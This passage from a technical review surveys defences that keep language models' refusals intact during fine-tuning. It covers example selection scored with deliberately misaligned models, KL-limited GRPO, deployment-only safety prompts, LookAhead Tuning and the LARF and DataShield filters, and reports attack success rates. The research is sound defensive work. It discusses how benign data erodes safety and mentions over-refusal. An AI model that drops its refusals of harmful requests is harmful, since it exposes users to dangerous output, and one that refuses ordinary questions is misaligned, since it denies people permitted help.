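The selection method looks for harmless examples that misaligned models find hard to reproduce. Kaczér and colleagues first trained several models to be misaligned, using domains other than the simulated customer's. For each candidate answer they computed the average loss per token under the original model, $L_{\text{ref}}$, and under the misaligned models, $L_{\text{mis}}$. The score is

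$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon}.$$

If the losses are 1.2 and 0.8, the score is about 0.5. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps short answers with a tiny $L_{\text{ref}}$ from dominating the ranking.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, because the misaligned models rarely refuse. Training on these examples led to more incoherent answers to general questions. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed every response that had a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. On the larger model, removing refusals lowered broad misalignment from 11.3% to 4.5%.

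They describe the prompts in this part of WildGuardMix as harmless. If so, the removed responses were mostly over-refusals, which had been hard to avoid in building WildGuardMix. A model that learns from such examples may apologise when someone asks an ordinary question, and the judge could well rate that as incoherent. Refusals also take up space in the mix that varied examples of good behaviour could have filled.

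None of this shows that a model can keep its refusals without training on refusals. The experiment used 24 general questions to measure how often the answers were broadly misaligned, not whether the models still refused harmful prompts. A model could answer everyday questions kindly and sensibly and still comply with a harmful request. The mixed-in examples were also helpful answers to ordinary instructions, similar to those in Alpaca, and fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues. A provider that wants to preserve refusals should therefore not remove refusals of harmful prompts from its safety set because of this result.

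### Reinforcement fine-tuning under a KL limit

Some providers also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A common safeguard lowers the reward by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference. This works like the KL penalty on the customer's data, except that the responses come from the model being trained.

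Kaczér and colleagues tested the cost of this limit on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. These are the accuracies on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| GRPO without a KL limit | 90.7 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 87.7 |
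| GRPO, $\beta=0.3$ | 78.3 |
| GRPO, $\beta=1$ | 61.3 |
| GRPO with 5% interleaved examples | 91.3 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 91.0 |
| GRPO with persona vectors, weak | 66.0 |
| GRPO with persona vectors, strong | 38.3 |

A light KL limit lowered performance by three points, little more than the variation between runs, while a heavy one removed all the benefit of training. Persona vectors had worked well in supervised fine-tuning but failed badly here, probably because supervised training supplies the right answers, whereas here the model has to produce them itself while the added direction disrupts what it writes.

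The experiment measured only mathematics accuracy, so it shows how much a KL limit reduces that accuracy but not whether the limit preserves refusals. The limit applies only to the customer's prompts, so it does not directly constrain responses to harmful prompts.

### Changing the prompts

A fine-tuned model seems to be least safe when its prompts look like those in its training data. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to protect refusals without changing the loss. They advise fine-tuning without a safety prompt (a standing instruction to be helpful and safe) and adding one at deployment.

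In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on GSM8K and tested on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful prompts. The attack success rate was 18.1% when the safety prompt was included in both training and use, but 1.1% when it was included only in use. Mathematics accuracy was 33.5% and 30.0% respectively, compared with 6.5% for the original model with the same prompt. Training with the safety prompt apparently teaches the model to answer whatever follows it, which weakens the prompt's effect.

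The method can also help when a safety set has gaps. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 harmful prompts that blended into mathematics problems. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data left the model vulnerable to these prompts, but using the safety prompt only after training greatly reduced the failures. The models tested are old, and the protection works only if whoever deploys the model keeps the safety prompt.

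*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training prompts instead. One version adds the first six tokens of the answer to the end of each prompt. The model can then predict those tokens easily, so they produce little loss and training hardly changes how responses begin. The other version adds a neutral phrase such as "Let's solve this problem" to both the prompt and the answer, which avoids revealing the answer's real opening. Neither version changes the prompts when the model is in use.

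On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the neutral phrase worked better. After training on dialogue summaries, 3.3% of responses to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 30.9% after plain fine-tuning. The task score fell only from 52.7 to 51.7. The protection was weaker against jailbreaks, where 43.3% of responses were unsafe, compared with 69.4% after plain fine-tuning and 9.7% before fine-tuning. Training took about 2.6% longer.

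LookAhead Tuning also did much better than constrained fine-tuning, which left 30.3% of responses unsafe on the same task. Qi and colleagues found a very similar rate when they left out learning-rate warm-up, so Liu and colleagues may have run constrained fine-tuning without it. With warm-up, Qi and colleagues reached 3.2% on dialogue summaries, about the same as LookAhead Tuning.

### Removing risky examples from benign data

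If some benign examples weaken refusals and others don't, a provider could remove the ones that do before training. Ordinary content filters can't find them, because they contain nothing harmful. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, use the model's hidden states to look for them, with a method called LARF. They first find the layer that most affects refusal, by scaling each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counting how many borderline prompts the model refuses. At that layer, they compute two average hidden states, one for harmful prompts followed by refusals and one for the same prompts followed by harmful answers. LARF treats a benign example as risky if its hidden state is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for refusals.

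The ranking predicts how much training on the examples weakens safety. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the 1,000 riskiest examples in Alpaca, its attack success rate on HarmBench was 39%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random examples and 0% for the 1,000 safest.

Removing the riskiest examples from ordinary task data helped less. On code, medical questions and mathematics, LARF lowered attack success on DirectHarm4 by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with removing random examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on code, the rate fell from 28.0% to 22.0%, but it had been 11.3% before fine-tuning, so most of the increase remained. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that examples with little gradient conflict damaged safety about as much as those with a lot.

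Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter in *DataShield*. They measure how far each example would push the model along a compliance direction, which they estimate by subtracting the hidden states of refusals from those of harmful answers to the same prompts. They also found that after benign fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but its hidden states had moved towards compliance. Open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to cause this shift, which is a problem for a filter because many customers want to train on that kind of data.

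### Where harmful prompts return

These methods differ in how much harmful material they need before the final test:

| Method | Harmful material needed before the final test |
|---|---|
| Better training settings | Harmful prompts to compare settings |
| AsFT | None for the penalty itself, though the vendor's safety training shaped the alignment direction |
| KL penalty on the customer's data | Harmful training sets to choose $\lambda$ |
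| Persona vectors | Responses written under an "evil" system prompt |
| Interleaving selected examples | Several models trained on harmful examples |
| Safety prompt only in use | Harmful prompts to compare prompt templates |
| LookAhead Tuning | Harmful prompts to choose how much of the answer to preview |
| LARF and DataShield | Harmful prompts with both refusals and harmful answers |

The filters require more hazardous material than a simple safety set, which contains refusals but no harmful answers. Selecting interleaved examples does too, because it depends on models that someone has deliberately made worse. A classifier that adjusts the penalty weight, as in *Learning to Stay Safe*, also has to learn from examples of harmful behaviour. In each case, though, the provider can do the work once per model and reuse the result for every customer.

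Choosing settings takes fewer prompts and no written refusals, but it can distort the final test. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings on 100 harmful prompts, and the true attack success rate is 5% for all of them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one setting will show a rate of 1% or less is about 53%. The developer would pick that setting and report a fivefold improvement that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues describe no separate set of prompts for choosing their best settings, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those they report. A developer who trains without harmful prompts therefore still needs two sets of them, one for choosing the settings and another for measuring the result.
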